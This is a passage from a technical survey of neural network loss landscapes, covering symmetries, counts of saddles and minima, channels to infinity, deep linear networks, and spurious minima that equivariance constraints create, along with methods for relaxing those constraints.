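The theorem assumes that the smallest network with zero loss has only one solution, apart from reorderings, and that the activation function is smooth, which excludes ReLU. Şimşek and colleagues also proved that the connected set contains every global minimum, but only for unlimited data covering the whole input space and a restricted class of activation functions. That class excludes the standard sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), which have additional symmetries. According to *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), which builds on this work, later researchers used the same structure to recover a teacher's weights from overparameterized students, whose units cluster around the teacher's.

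### Counting saddles and global minima

Şimşek and colleagues also counted how many flat pieces, or affine subspaces, the two kinds of critical points form. Splitting the units of an r-unit network to fill m units means assigning each of the m units to one of the r originals, with every original used at least once. The number of ways to do this is

G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) i^m, for i from 1 to r,

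where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from r. For r = 3 and m = 5, this is 3⁵ − 3·2⁵ + 3 = 150. Each critical point of the narrow network, counting reorderings as one point, gives this many separate subspaces of critical points.

The number of subspaces of global minima, T(r, m), is larger than G(r, m) when m exceeds r, because some units can also cancel each other out or have zero outgoing weight. For a teacher with four units and a student with five, 240 subspaces have a duplicated unit and 120 have a unit with no effect, so T(4, 5) = 360. The formulas give the following counts for students of different widths learning from this teacher.

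| Student width | Critical subspaces from one critical point of a three-unit network | Subspaces of global minima |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 24 |
| 5 | 150 | 360 |
| 6 | 540 | 3,720 |

Larger teachers require more extra student units before subspaces of global minima outnumber those generated by the critical points of narrower networks. If the task requires 30 units and the student has 31, each critical point of a 29-unit network generates about 6.6 times as many subspaces as there are subspaces of global minima. With enough extra units, subspaces of global minima always become the majority, provided that the number of distinct critical points in the narrower networks does not grow too quickly with the teacher's size.

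The training results are consistent with these counts. With a four-unit teacher and 50 random starting points, students with five units reached a global minimum in only some of the runs, while students with 45 units always did. But the counts alone do not explain the failures. Every subspace counts equally, regardless of how many starting points lead to it, and most of the critical subspaces may consist of saddles, which slow training but do not usually stop it. The paper does show a five-unit student stuck at a local minimum.

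### Channels to infinity

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) measured how often training ends at duplicated units. They trained networks with two inputs, one to five hidden units and one output, following gradient flow until it converged. Between 10% and 30% of runs without biases ended on a segment of minima with duplicated units, but almost no runs with biases did.

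However, many other runs ended with two units whose incoming weights were nearly equal and whose outgoing weights were very large and of opposite sign. These runs were still moving, along what the paper calls a channel to infinity. Write the incoming weights as w + εu and w − εu, where u is a vector of length one, and the outgoing weights as c/2 + b/(2ε) and c/2 − b/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the incoming weights merge, the outgoing weights diverge, and the pair's output approaches

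cφ(w·x) + b(u·x)φ′(w·x).

The second term is a derivative of the activation function, which the two units approximate by a difference. For example, two softplus units with incoming weights 1.01 and 0.99 and outgoing weights 50 and −50 together compute almost exactly x/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 2, the pair and the formula both give about 1.762. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of term a gated linear unit, because the factor φ′(w·x) controls how much of the linear signal u·x passes through. No pair of ordinary units with finite weights computes it exactly, so the loss can keep falling as the weights grow.

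Far out, a channel runs parallel to a line of split units, in the direction of increasing μ. The two may not be close, since the other weights may have changed considerably by the time a training run enters the channel. For small ε, the loss differs from its final value by an amount approximately proportional to ε², and the slope along the channel is approximately proportional to ε³, so progress is extremely slow at ε = 0.01.

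Such a run is easy to mistake for one that has reached a flat local minimum. Numerical solvers for gradient flow never stopped in the channels, but 1/ε did not get beyond a few hundred in reasonable computing time. Gradient descent with a fixed step size η gets stuck earlier, because the curvature across the channel grows as 1/ε² and descent becomes unstable once the largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. As a result, ε cannot fall much below a multiple of √η. A penalty on large weights also halts the run at a finite point.

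Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks on several regression tasks and found channels in every task, more often when the target function was rougher. They counted a run as ending in a channel only if its weights were very large, two incoming weight vectors pointed in almost the same direction, and over 90% of the movement was in the weights of the units involved. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, and in one example with two hidden units, the best solution was at the end of a channel. They derived the limit analytically for that example, but they have no general proof that the loss keeps falling along a channel all the way to infinity.

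Fukumizu and Amari recount that earlier work had identified local minima in a small network learning XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Later proofs showed that those minima lay at infinite weights and that a descending path led from every finite point to the global minimum. The ReLU model with all outgoing weights fixed at one cannot have channels that lead to minima at infinity, because such channels require outgoing weights of opposite sign.

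## Deep linear networks

Without an activation function, a network has even more symmetry than the networks above, yet with the squared loss and fully connected layers it has no spurious minima. A deep linear network computes

f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} … W_1 x,

where W_h is the weight matrix of layer h. The output is always a linear function of the input, so extra layers do not let the network compute anything new. The loss is still not convex in the weights, because it depends on their products.

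### Invertible matrices between layers

In a deep linear network, replacing W_h by DW_h and W_{h+1} by W_{h+1}D⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D of the right size, leaves the product W_{h+1}W_h and the network's output unchanged. With two hidden units, for example, we can add the second unit's incoming weights to the first's and subtract the first unit's outgoing weights from the second's. Reordering the hidden units is the special case in which D is a permutation matrix. Zhao and colleagues list the full group of invertible matrices as a symmetry of linear layers. A typical activation function, applied to each unit separately, breaks most of these symmetries but preserves the permutations.

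These transformations need not preserve lengths, but they still map critical points to critical points. Each is an invertible linear map of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged, so by the chain rule the gradient is zero at a point exactly when it is zero at the point's image. Since D can vary continuously, a nonzero critical point belongs to a continuous family. In a network with one hidden layer of ten units whose overall matrix W_2W_1 has rank ten, the invertible matrices turn a critical point into a 100-dimensional family, which contains every copy made by reordering the units. The loss is constant on the family, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for each of the 100 directions along it.

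The weights that compute a given matrix can form separate pieces, because an invertible matrix can change continuously into the identity while staying invertible only if its determinant is positive. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, counted the pieces for a network of any depth. Let r be the width of the narrowest layer, including the input and output, and let b be the number of hidden layers with exactly r units. The weights form 2^b pieces if the matrix has rank r, and one piece if it has lower rank.

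In a layer of width r, swapping two units leads to a different piece because the permutation matrix has determinant −1. Cycling three units stays in the same piece because that matrix has determinant 1. Adding one unit to each layer of width r joins all the pieces if r stays the same, much as one extra unit joined the global minima of the smooth nonlinear networks above.

### The theorem and its assumptions

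Let the columns of X be the training inputs and the columns of Y the targets. The squared loss of a linear network with weight matrices W_1, …, W_L is ½‖W_L…W_1X − Y‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that every local minimum of this loss is global for networks with one hidden layer that is narrower than the input and output, and they conjectured that the same holds for deeper networks. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved the conjecture for any depth and any layer widths, and showed that every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle.

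The proof assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that the output is no wider than the input, and that YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ has distinct eigenvalues. Noisy data with at least as many examples as input coordinates normally satisfy the rank and eigenvalue conditions. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017), by Haihao Lu and Kenji Kawaguchi, gives a simpler proof, which shows that each local minimum of the deep network corresponds to a local minimum of a shallow problem, so depth alone adds no bad local minima.

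Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that each path through the network is switched on or off at random, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over this randomness turns the ReLU network into a linear one. The assumption fails in real ReLU networks, where the inputs and weights determine which units are active, and even the single ReLU unit described at the start has a spurious minimum.

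### Which directions a critical point fits

Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one and that the target is Mx for a fixed matrix M. The loss is then ½‖W − M‖², where W is the overall matrix W_L…W_1. The singular value decomposition writes M as a sum of rank-one terms,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_m u_m v_mᵀ,

in which the vectors uᵢ are perpendicular and of length one, and so are the vᵢ. Each term takes the part of the input along vᵢ and returns it along uᵢ, multiplied by the singular value σᵢ. Assume that the singular values are positive and distinct, in decreasing order.

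At every critical point, W is the sum of a subset of these terms, and the loss is half the sum of σᵢ² over the missing terms. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, showed that every subset of at most r terms occurs at some critical point. At the global minima, W contains the r largest terms. The same results hold for correlated inputs after a linear change of input coordinates, which the first layer can absorb.

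The smallest useful example has two inputs, two outputs, one hidden unit and the target M = diag(2, 1). With incoming weights a and outgoing weights b, the overall matrix is baᵀ, which has rank at most one, so the network cannot fit both diagonal entries. Setting the gradient to zero gives

|a|²b = Ma and |b|²a = Mb.

Combining the two equations gives M²a = |a|²|b|²a, so a must be zero or point along a coordinate axis. This leaves three possible overall matrices. The Hessian eigenvalues below are for a = b.

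| Overall matrix | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 0) | 0.5 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | global minimum |
| diag(0, 1) | 2 | 3, 2, 0, −1 | saddle |
| zero matrix | 2.5 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | saddle |

Each of the first two rows represents a curve of weights, since multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. The zero eigenvalues correspond to the direction along the curve. Each curve has two branches, one for positive multipliers and one for negative multipliers, which agrees with the count 2^b when the exponent b is 1.

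The second row is a saddle because the network can gradually exchange the weaker direction for the stronger one. If a = (sin θ, cos θ) and b is kept at its best value, Ma, the loss is 2 − 1.5 sin²θ, which falls steadily from 2 at θ = 0 to the global minimum of 0.5 at θ = 90°. The same exchange works at any critical point that fits one direction and omits a stronger one. Trager and colleagues proved that, in the set of matrices of rank at most r, the number of directions of negative curvature equals the number of pairs of a fitted direction and a stronger omitted one. With r = 1 and three singular values in decreasing order, a critical point that fits the first has no directions of negative curvature, one that fits the second has one, and one that fits the third has two.

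If the target has rank one, say diag(2, 0), the network can fit it exactly. All other critical points are saddles with overall matrix zero and loss 2. Kawaguchi's theorem doesn't cover this target because one singular value is zero, but its conclusion still holds.

### Strict and non-strict saddles

A saddle is strict if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there, and non-strict otherwise. At a non-strict saddle, the loss still falls in some direction, but only through terms of third or higher order. With one hidden layer, every saddle is strict under the assumptions above, but deeper networks have both kinds.

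A chain of three single weights is enough to show this. Its loss is

L = ½(w₃w₂w₁ − 1)².

At the origin all second derivatives are zero, and nearby L ≈ ½ − w₁w₂w₃, so the origin is a non-strict saddle. At w₁ = 1, w₂ = w₃ = 0 the network computes the zero function, as it does at the origin, but the Hessian eigenvalues are 1, 0 and −1, so this saddle is strict. Two saddles with the same network function and loss can therefore have different curvature.

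The difference affects training time. If all three weights start at 0.01, gradient flow takes about 100 units of time to leave the neighbourhood of the origin. With only two weights in the chain, the origin is a strict saddle and the flow takes about five.

The origin is also the most symmetric point. Reversing the signs of all the weights in two adjacent layers leaves the output unchanged, and the origin is the only point that every such reversal leaves in place. By the principle of symmetric criticality, the origin is therefore a critical point in any network with two or more layers, and no other critical point has a higher loss.

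Achour and colleagues found a condition that separates the two kinds of saddle. A saddle is strict if its overall matrix omits a direction stronger than one it fits. Otherwise W is the best approximation of some rank s below r, and the only way to improve is to fit another direction. The test then goes through every pair of layers:

1. Remove the two layers. This leaves the product of the layers between them, and the product of the layers outside them, joined through the matrix XYᵀ. If no layers lie between them, the first product is the identity.
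2. Compare the ranks of both products with s. Neither can be smaller than s.
3. If both ranks exceed s for at least one pair, the saddle is strict. If every pair leaves at least one product of rank exactly s, it is non-strict.

Changing two layers at once can start to fit a new direction only if the products of the remaining layers have high enough rank to transmit it. In the three-weight chain at (1, 0, 0), removing the two zero weights leaves a weight of 1, which has rank one, so the saddle is strict. The saddle at the origin is not strict, because removing any two weights leaves a weight of zero.

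Non-strict saddles occur at r different values of the loss, one for each s from 0 to r − 1. Achour and colleagues trained five-layer linear networks on random data, starting each run near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. The Adam optimizer left strict saddles quickly but often stayed near non-strict ones for many epochs. A run stopped during that time can look as if it has reached a minimum.

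### Functions and parametrizations

The loss of a network is a composition of two maps, one from the weights to the function they compute and one from that function to its loss. Trager and colleagues call a critical point *pure* if the function is itself a critical point among all the functions the network can compute, and *spurious* if it is critical only because of the parametrization. A spurious critical point in this sense need not be a spurious minimum, and for linear networks it is essentially always a saddle.

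The loss ½(aw − 1)² has a critical point at a = w = 0 because small changes to a and w there do not change the product aw to first order. The zero function is not a critical point of the loss as a function of z = aw, since ½(z − 1)² has slope −1 at z = 0. At a = 0, w = 1, the network also computes the zero function, but increasing a lowers the loss.

Trager and colleagues proved that if the overall matrix at a critical point has rank below r, and the loss as a function of that matrix has a nonzero slope there, then other weights arbitrarily close to the point compute the same function but are not critical. Such a point must be a saddle. If it were a local minimum, the closest of these other weights would have the same loss and lie in the same neighbourhood, so they would also be local minima and therefore critical, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning excludes a local maximum.

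For a smooth convex loss, a spurious minimum must be pure and its overall matrix must have rank r. Whether spurious minima exist therefore depends only on the set of functions and the loss.

If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, a deep linear network can compute every linear map between them. The set of these maps is convex, so a convex loss has no suboptimal local minima on it. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017), by Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht, proves that the same holds for the loss as a function of the network's weights, provided the loss is convex and differentiable. The paper also shows that differentiability is needed, because a convex loss with kinks can have suboptimal local minima.

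If a hidden layer is narrower than both, the network can compute only matrices of rank at most r, and this set is not convex. The squared loss still has no spurious minima, but this is a special property of that loss. In the example with target diag(2, 1) and one hidden unit, let errors in the two off-diagonal entries count three times as much:

L = ½[(W₁₁ − 2)² + (W₂₂ − 1)² + 3W₁₂² + 3W₂₁²].

This is still a convex function of W. At a = b = (0, 1), the Hessian eigenvalues are now 5, 2, 1 and 0. The loss is constant along the zero direction, as before, so the point is a local minimum. It is spurious because its loss is 2, while diag(2, 0) has a loss of 0.5. Rotating a towards the stronger direction creates off-diagonal entries, and the extra penalty on them now outweighs the gain. A second hidden unit would remove the spurious minimum by letting the network compute every 2 × 2 matrix.

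Trager and colleagues found the same effect for 3 × 3 matrices of rank one. The ordinary squared loss has three critical points on this set. After almost any linear change of coordinates on the nine entries, it has 39, counting complex ones, and random examples often had several real local minima. Changing only the parametrization has less effect. Dividing every weight matrix except the last by its norm, a simple model of weight normalization, adds no new critical functions.

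### Invariance to permutations of the input

Permutations can also act on the data. A linear map is invariant under a group of input permutations if permuting the input in any of these ways leaves the output unchanged. The group divides the input coordinates into orbits, which are sets of coordinates that its permutations can move to one another's positions. The matrix of an invariant map has identical columns within each orbit. For instance, rotating a 14 × 14 image in steps of 90° divides its 196 pixels into 49 orbits of four.

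An invariant network can therefore add up the inputs in each orbit and apply an ordinary linear network to the sums. In *Geometry of Linear Neural Networks*, Kohn, Sattelberger and Shahverdi (2023) used this reduction to show that a single architecture, with shared weights in the first layer, can compute all invariant maps of rank at most r. The squared loss on these maps has no spurious minima. With q orbits and m outputs, it has C(min(q, m), r) critical points among the invariant matrices if r is at most min(q, m) and the data are generic.

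*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) compares building the invariance into the network with data augmentation and regularization. Data augmentation trains an unrestricted network on every permuted copy of each example. Regularization adds a penalty λ‖WG‖² to the loss, where the matrix G is chosen so that WG = 0 exactly when W is invariant.

Built-in invariance and augmentation have the same critical matrices of rank r, including the same global minimum. Averaging over all permuted copies makes the unrestricted least-squares solution invariant. Each critical point is built from a subset of that solution's singular directions, in suitably scaled coordinates, so it is invariant too. With regularization, the global minimum is only approximately invariant for finite λ, but it changes continuously with λ and approaches the invariant minimum as λ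 grows. In all three cases, every critical point other than the global minimum is a saddle.

The table gives the number of critical matrices of rank r for generic data, in a small example and in the setting of the paper's main experiment.

| Method | 8 inputs in 3 orbits, 6 outputs, r = 2 | 196 inputs in 49 orbits, 9 outputs, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 3 | 126 |
| Data augmentation | 3 | 126 |
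| Regularization | 15 | 126 |

Duan and Montúfar state the count for the first two methods as C(q, r), which is correct only if there are at least as many outputs as orbits. The numbers above come from Kohn and colleagues' general formula. Regularization has more critical points than the other two methods when there are fewer orbits than outputs, but not in the experiment, where the nine outputs set the limit for all three methods.

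The experiment used 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 8, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, and a network with five hidden units. All three methods converged in about 500 epochs to similar accuracy, given a suitable λ. The part of W that was not invariant grew and then shrank towards zero under augmentation, but it did not vanish under regularization. Augmentation needed four times as many examples as the built-in method and about four times as many weights.

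### Equivariance splits the set of functions

A linear map is equivariant under a group of permutations if permuting the input permutes the output in the same way, so its matrix W satisfies WP = PW for every permutation matrix P in the group. For the group of all permutations of d coordinates, these matrices form the fixed-point subspace of ΔS_d. Equivariant maps form a linear space, but those of bounded rank usually form a set with several components.

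Two coordinates and a single swap are enough to see why. The equivariant matrices have the form

```
a  b
b  a
```

and determinant (a + b)(a − b). Such a matrix has rank at most one only if a = b or a = −b, so the set consists of two lines that cross at the zero matrix. On the first line, the matrix responds only to the sum of the inputs, and on the second only to their difference.

No linear network can compute all the maps on both lines and no others. In such a network, a + b and a − b would be polynomials in the weights, and their product would be zero for all weights. The product of two nonzero polynomials is never zero everywhere, so one of the factors must be zero for all weights, and the network can compute only maps on one line. These are maps on the first line if the swap leaves the hidden unit's value unchanged, and on the second if the swap reverses its sign.

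The target with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 doubles (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so it is the earlier target diag(2, 1) in rotated coordinates. The lowest loss is 0.5 on the first line and 2 on the second. In an unrestricted network with one hidden unit, the point with loss 2 is a saddle, because rotating the fitted direction from (1, −1) towards (1, 1) lowers the loss. The matrices along that path are not equivariant. A path through equivariant matrices of rank at most one can reach the first line only through zero, where the loss is 2.5, so the saddle becomes a spurious minimum under this restriction.

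Kohn and colleagues worked out the components for the group generated by any single permutation. In suitable coordinates, the equivariant matrices consist of separate blocks whose ranks add up to the rank of the whole matrix. Each way of distributing the largest allowed rank among the blocks gives one component. For 3 × 3 images and rotation by 90°, there are three blocks, with ranks of at most 3, 2 and 4, and the rank of the last must be even. A total rank of three can be split as (3, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2) or (0, 1, 2), which gives five components. For each component there is a network that can cover it, but no single network can cover all five.

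On each component, the squared loss splits into an ordinary low-rank problem for each block, so for generic data it has only one local minimum on that component. Different components meet only at matrices of rank below r, so if the best matrix on a component has rank r, it is a local minimum among all equivariant matrices of rank at most r, even if another component contains a matrix with much lower loss. Training cannot move to the better component, because the architecture fixes the component.

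The number of components can be enormous. Kohn and colleagues trained linear networks with a hidden layer of width 99 to reproduce 28 × 28 MNIST images that had been shifted sideways by up to six pixels. Requiring equivariance to sideways shifts gives 72,425,986,088,826 components. They chose a component that assigned most of the rank to low spatial frequencies, where these images vary most, and compared it with other designs.

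| Network | Loss per pixel on test images |
|---|---|
| No equivariance, rank 99 | 0.0057 |
| Equivariant, mostly low frequencies, rank 99 | 0.0082 |
| Equivariant, equal rank at every frequency | 0.0206 |
| Equivariant, high frequencies only | 0.1063 |

The last two networks had a total rank above 99 and still did worse than the second, so the distribution of rank mattered more than the total. The unrestricted network had the lowest loss but used 155,232 weights, compared with 5,544 for the low-frequency design. Part of its advantage may come from the data, which contain few of the large shifts that would split a digit across the edges of the image.

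With the squared loss, neither symmetry nor a rank bound alone creates a spurious minimum in these linear models. Gradually replacing a weaker direction with a stronger one lowers the loss, unless equivariance and the rank bound together rule out the intermediate matrices.

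## Spurious minima in networks built to be equivariant

In a network with an activation function, equivariance can create spurious minima even without the rank bound that was necessary in the linear case. Xie and Smidt traced some of these minima to reorderings of the hidden units that the equivariance constraint rules out. They proved that under certain conditions, when such a reordering is ruled out, the constrained network must have a second minimum, which can be spurious.

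### An ordinary network with constrained weights

Let each member g of a group permute the input coordinates by a matrix P_g and the hidden units by a matrix Q_g. The first layer is equivariant if

WP_g = Q_gW for every g.

These equations are linear in W, so their solutions form a linear subspace of the weight space of an ordinary network. An activation function that acts on each unit separately preserves equivariance, because reordering the units before or after applying it gives the same result. If the network then adds up its hidden units, its output does not change when the group permutes the inputs. Other group actions on the hidden units don't work with every activation function, so Xie and Smidt study permutations. Their setting includes group convolutions and Deep Sets, a design for unordered inputs.

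When S_3 permutes three inputs and three hidden units in the same way, the constrained subspace is the fixed-point subspace of ΔS_3, which consists of the 3×3 weight matrices with a on the diagonal and b everywhere else. Training this equivariant network amounts to training an ordinary three-unit network with its nine weights restricted to this two-dimensional subspace.

### Hidden symmetries

In the ordinary network, swapping the first two hidden units leaves the output unchanged. It also turns W into

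```
b  a  b
a  b  b
b  b  a
```

which violates the constraint unless a = b. Xie and Smidt call this a hidden symmetry, meaning a symmetry of the unconstrained network that is not a symmetry of the constrained one. In the abstract of the published version, Xie and Smidt describe such symmetries as "broken by choice of constraint enforcement". The swapped matrix computes the same invariant function as before, but the constraint has already fixed which hidden unit goes with which input.

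The fixed-point subspace of all the reorderings consists of matrices with three equal rows, and it meets the constrained subspace along the line a = b. Xie and Smidt's lemma gives a condition under which a critical point of the loss restricted to such an intersection is also a critical point of the loss on the whole constrained subspace. For a group H of hidden symmetries that acts by orthogonal maps, the condition is that every direction in the constrained subspace is a sum of two directions in that subspace, one inside the fixed-point subspace of H and one perpendicular to it. At a point fixed by H, the slope in the perpendicular direction is zero by the argument for symmetric criticality. The slope in the other direction is zero because the point is critical on the intersection.

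In the example, the first direction raises a and b equally, and the second raises a by two units for every unit it lowers b. The condition depends on the choice of H. The group of all six reorderings of the hidden units satisfies it, but the group that swaps only two of them does not, even though both give the line a = b.

### A wall with a minimum on each side

When the intersection has one dimension fewer than the constrained subspace, it is a wall that divides the subspace in two. The constrained gradient at a point on the wall has no component across it, so gradient flow cannot cross. (Gradient descent with large steps can still jump over.) The theorem on induced minima makes three further assumptions:

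1. The constrained loss has a minimum that is not on the wall.
2. At some distance C from the origin, the loss increases outwards in every direction.
3. The Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at any critical point.

The constrained loss must then have a second minimum. By the lemma, the lowest point on the wall within distance C is a critical point. If it is a minimum of the constrained loss, it is the second minimum. If not, the loss has negative curvature in some direction that leaves the wall. Moving either way along that direction lowers the loss, so both sides contain points lower than any on the wall within distance C. The lowest point on each side is therefore not on the wall, and by the second assumption it is not on the outer boundary, so each side has its own minimum.

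The printed theorem omits the lemma's condition, although the proof needs it. For example, with the loss ½(x + y − 1)² and the constraint y = 0, swapping x and y is a hidden symmetry. Its fixed line, x = y, meets the constrained line only at the origin, so the intersection has one dimension fewer than the constrained line. But the constrained loss, ½(x − 1)², has a single minimum. The lemma's condition fails here because the constrained line is neither parallel nor perpendicular to the fixed line.

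Walls also exist in unconstrained networks, where they are harmless. A network with one input, two hidden units and fixed outgoing weights has a wall at w₁ = w₂, but swapping the units maps each side onto the other, so a minimum on one side has a copy on the other. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proved that strong weight decay or gradient noise can make training settle on the mirror surface of such a symmetry. A hidden symmetry instead moves points on one side of the wall out of the constrained subspace, so the two sides may represent different functions, and a minimum on the wrong side can be spurious.

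### Two inputs and three inputs

With two inputs and the group S_2, swapping the rows of W exchanges a and b. The new matrix still satisfies the constraint, so the symmetry is not hidden and the two minima are copies of each other. S_3 is the smallest permutation group for which the two minima can differ.

If the teacher is the 3 × 3 identity and the inputs are standard Gaussian, the loss has a closed form in a and b, which gives the following critical points.

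| Position | a | b | Loss | Type in the constrained subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's side | 1 | 0 | 0 | global minimum |
| On the wall | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.242 | saddle |
| Other side | −0.318 | 0.659 | 0.024 | spurious minimum |

The saddle on the wall is the student with nine equal weights described earlier. The wall guarantees a second minimum besides the teacher. If the starting weights are equally likely to lie on either side, gradient flow ends at the spurious minimum half the time. The loss there is about 2% of the loss of a network that always returns zero, so such a run could easily be mistaken for a success.

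### When hidden units merge

In larger equivariant networks, the hidden layer divides into *transitive blocks*, which are the orbits of the hidden units under the group. The three hidden units above form one block, and a unit that the group leaves in place is a block by itself.

Xie and Smidt proved that if two units in a block of m have the same incoming weights, a smaller transitive block can replace the block without changing the function, and the smaller block's size divides m. Because the network is equivariant, each group element maps a pair of units with equal incoming weights to another such pair. The units therefore fall into clusters of equal size, and a single unit can replace each cluster if its outgoing weights are the sum of the cluster's outgoing weights. A block of three can only collapse to one unit, which is why the line a = b is the only wall in the example. Group convolutions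 for S_3 use blocks of six, which can collapse to three, two or one.

A second theorem covers two blocks, neither of which can collapse by itself. If a unit in one has the same incoming weights as a unit in the other, the two blocks match unit for unit and can merge into one. Swapping two whole matching blocks is still a symmetry of the equivariant network, so Xie and Smidt do not expect this merging to harm training.

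A collapse may not produce a wall when the input has several channels, each consisting of three numbers that S_3 permutes. A hidden block then has a pair of weights (a, b) for each channel and collapses only if a = b in all of them. With two channels, the collapsed points form a set with two fewer dimensions than the weight space, instead of one fewer, so gradient flow can go around them and the theorem no longer applies. Equivariant networks used in practice usually have many channels.

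### The teacher–student experiments

Xie and Smidt tested the theorem on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, outgoing weights fixed at one and independent standard Gaussian inputs. They computed the loss exactly instead of sampling data. The group was S_3, and the input had five coordinates, three that the group permutes and two that it leaves alone. The hidden layer had one block of three permuted units and three units that the group leaves alone. (The paper gives the first block the symbol for a single unmoved unit, but the experiment requires three.)

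The teacher's weights were random. The student started with the same weights, except for the diagonal value a and the off-diagonal value b that connect the three permuted inputs to the three permuted hidden units. Only these two values varied. Plots of the loss showed two separate minima. Xie and Smidt then ran 100 steps of gradient descent from each starting pair (a, b), with a learning rate of 0.1. The starting pairs formed two regions, one leading to the global minimum and the other to the spurious one.

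When a and b were trained directly, the boundary between the regions was curved. Because a fills three entries of the matrix and b fills six, b changes twice as fast as a on the line a = b, so a training path can cross that line. Multiplying the diagonal parameter by √2 corrected for this, and the boundary became the line a = b. A boundary exists for any scaling, because there are still two minima.

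Xie and Smidt repeated the experiment for at least ten random teachers and found two minima in almost every case. In three plots the minima were hard to tell apart because the teacher was close to the wall, and in two others they lay outside the plotted range. The two minima were usually about equally far from the wall. The identity teacher fits this pattern, since a − b is 1 at its global minimum and about −0.98 at the spurious one. For two teachers, the most prominent boundary was one other than the wall. Xie and Smidt could not explain this but suspected further spurious minima that do not come from this symmetry. Their results map the final loss over chosen starting points and do not give failure rates for a standard random initialization. Replacing ReLU with the smooth error function usually gave extra minima too.

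A further experiment used rotations in three dimensions. The hidden layer was a function on the sphere, whose points act as hidden units that rotations permute. The input combined one rotation-invariant number, with weight θ₀, and one set of numbers that transforms like the spherical harmonics of degree L, with weight θ₁. The function on the sphere is constant when θ₁ = 0, which gives a wall. For odd L, exchanging opposite points of the sphere reverses the sign of θ₁, so the two minima are copies of each other, as they are for S_2. For even L, no such exchange exists, and the minima differed. The theorem does not apply when the input has two harmonic degrees and no invariant number, but multiple minima often appeared in that case too.

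### Relaxing the constraint

Xie and Smidt also trained a student from a bad starting point until it reached the spurious minimum, then removed the equivariance constraint completely and continued training. The Hessian of the unconstrained network had a negative eigenvalue at the spurious minimum, so without the constraint it was a saddle point. The loss fell to zero, while the violation of equivariance grew and then vanished. At the end, the Hessian was positive definite, and the weights were the teacher's with the hidden units in a different order.

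The identity teacher shows how such an escape can work. At the spurious minimum, the weight vectors of the three student units are arranged around the axis (1, 1, 1), each on the opposite side from the matching teacher unit. Rotating all three by 60° about this axis brings each close to a different teacher unit. The loss falls steadily from 0.024 to 0.014 halfway and 0.0003 at the end, and descent can then finish at

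```
0  1  0
0  0  1
1  0  0
```

where the loss is zero. The matrices along the way are not equivariant. The final matrix is equivariant again, but for different matrices Q_g. Xie and Smidt describe this as a different group representation in the hidden layer. In this example the two representations are equivalent and differ only in how they label the hidden units.

The labelling of the hidden units matters if the original constraint is restored at the end of training. The closest matrix that satisfies the constraint has 0 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. Its loss is 0.119, and it lies on the same side of the wall as the spurious minimum, so further constrained training would lead back to that minimum. Relabelling the hidden units before restoring the constraint would instead recover the teacher exactly.

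Several relaxation methods restore the original constraint. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues (2024), whose method Xie and Smidt describe, added an unconstrained linear term to each equivariant layer, penalized departures from equivariance and removed the extra term after training. The method improved results on various equivariant models, though often only slightly. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) relaxes the constraint with positional encodings, extra inputs that mark each element's position and so break the symmetry. The encodings shrink to zero during training, and the final models match or improve on strictly equivariant ones. Such methods can escape a minimum behind a wall only if the weights return to the original subspace on the other side of the wall.

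Other methods also adjust how much equivariance to keep. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) treats equivariance as a constraint that tightens gradually, and relaxes the requirement on the final model if the data break the symmetry. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) learns a separate degree of relaxation for each layer. Layers whose inputs and targets are fully symmetric converge to equivariance, and the others can stay approximately equivariant. Relaxation also helps when the data are not exactly symmetric, so better results from these methods do not by themselves show that the strictly equivariant network was stuck at a spurious minimum.

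Data augmentation is another alternative. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, under a compatibility condition, augmented and equivariant training have the same critical points in the equivariant subspace. The paper constructs examples of such points that are stable only under equivariant training. The spurious minimum for the identity teacher is also an example, because Gaussian inputs are already symmetric and augmentation would not change the loss.

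Xie and Smidt do not know in general when removing the constraint turns a spurious minimum into a saddle. Arjevani notes that the symmetry-based framework for computing Hessian eigenvalues applies unchanged to equivariant networks, which may help to answer this. Changing the optimizer is less promising. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) compared Adam and Muon on models that classify three-dimensional shapes. The two optimizers reached solutions with visibly different loss surfaces around them, but the paper notes that changing the optimizer does not change which minima exist.

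Learning the hidden representation along with the weights would remove the fixed labelling, but the result can depend on the starting point. In an exploratory experiment in *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025), a network learned how the group acts on its hidden layer. When this action started close to the identity, the network ended up with too many hidden directions that the group leaves unchanged, possibly because the starting point limited the search.

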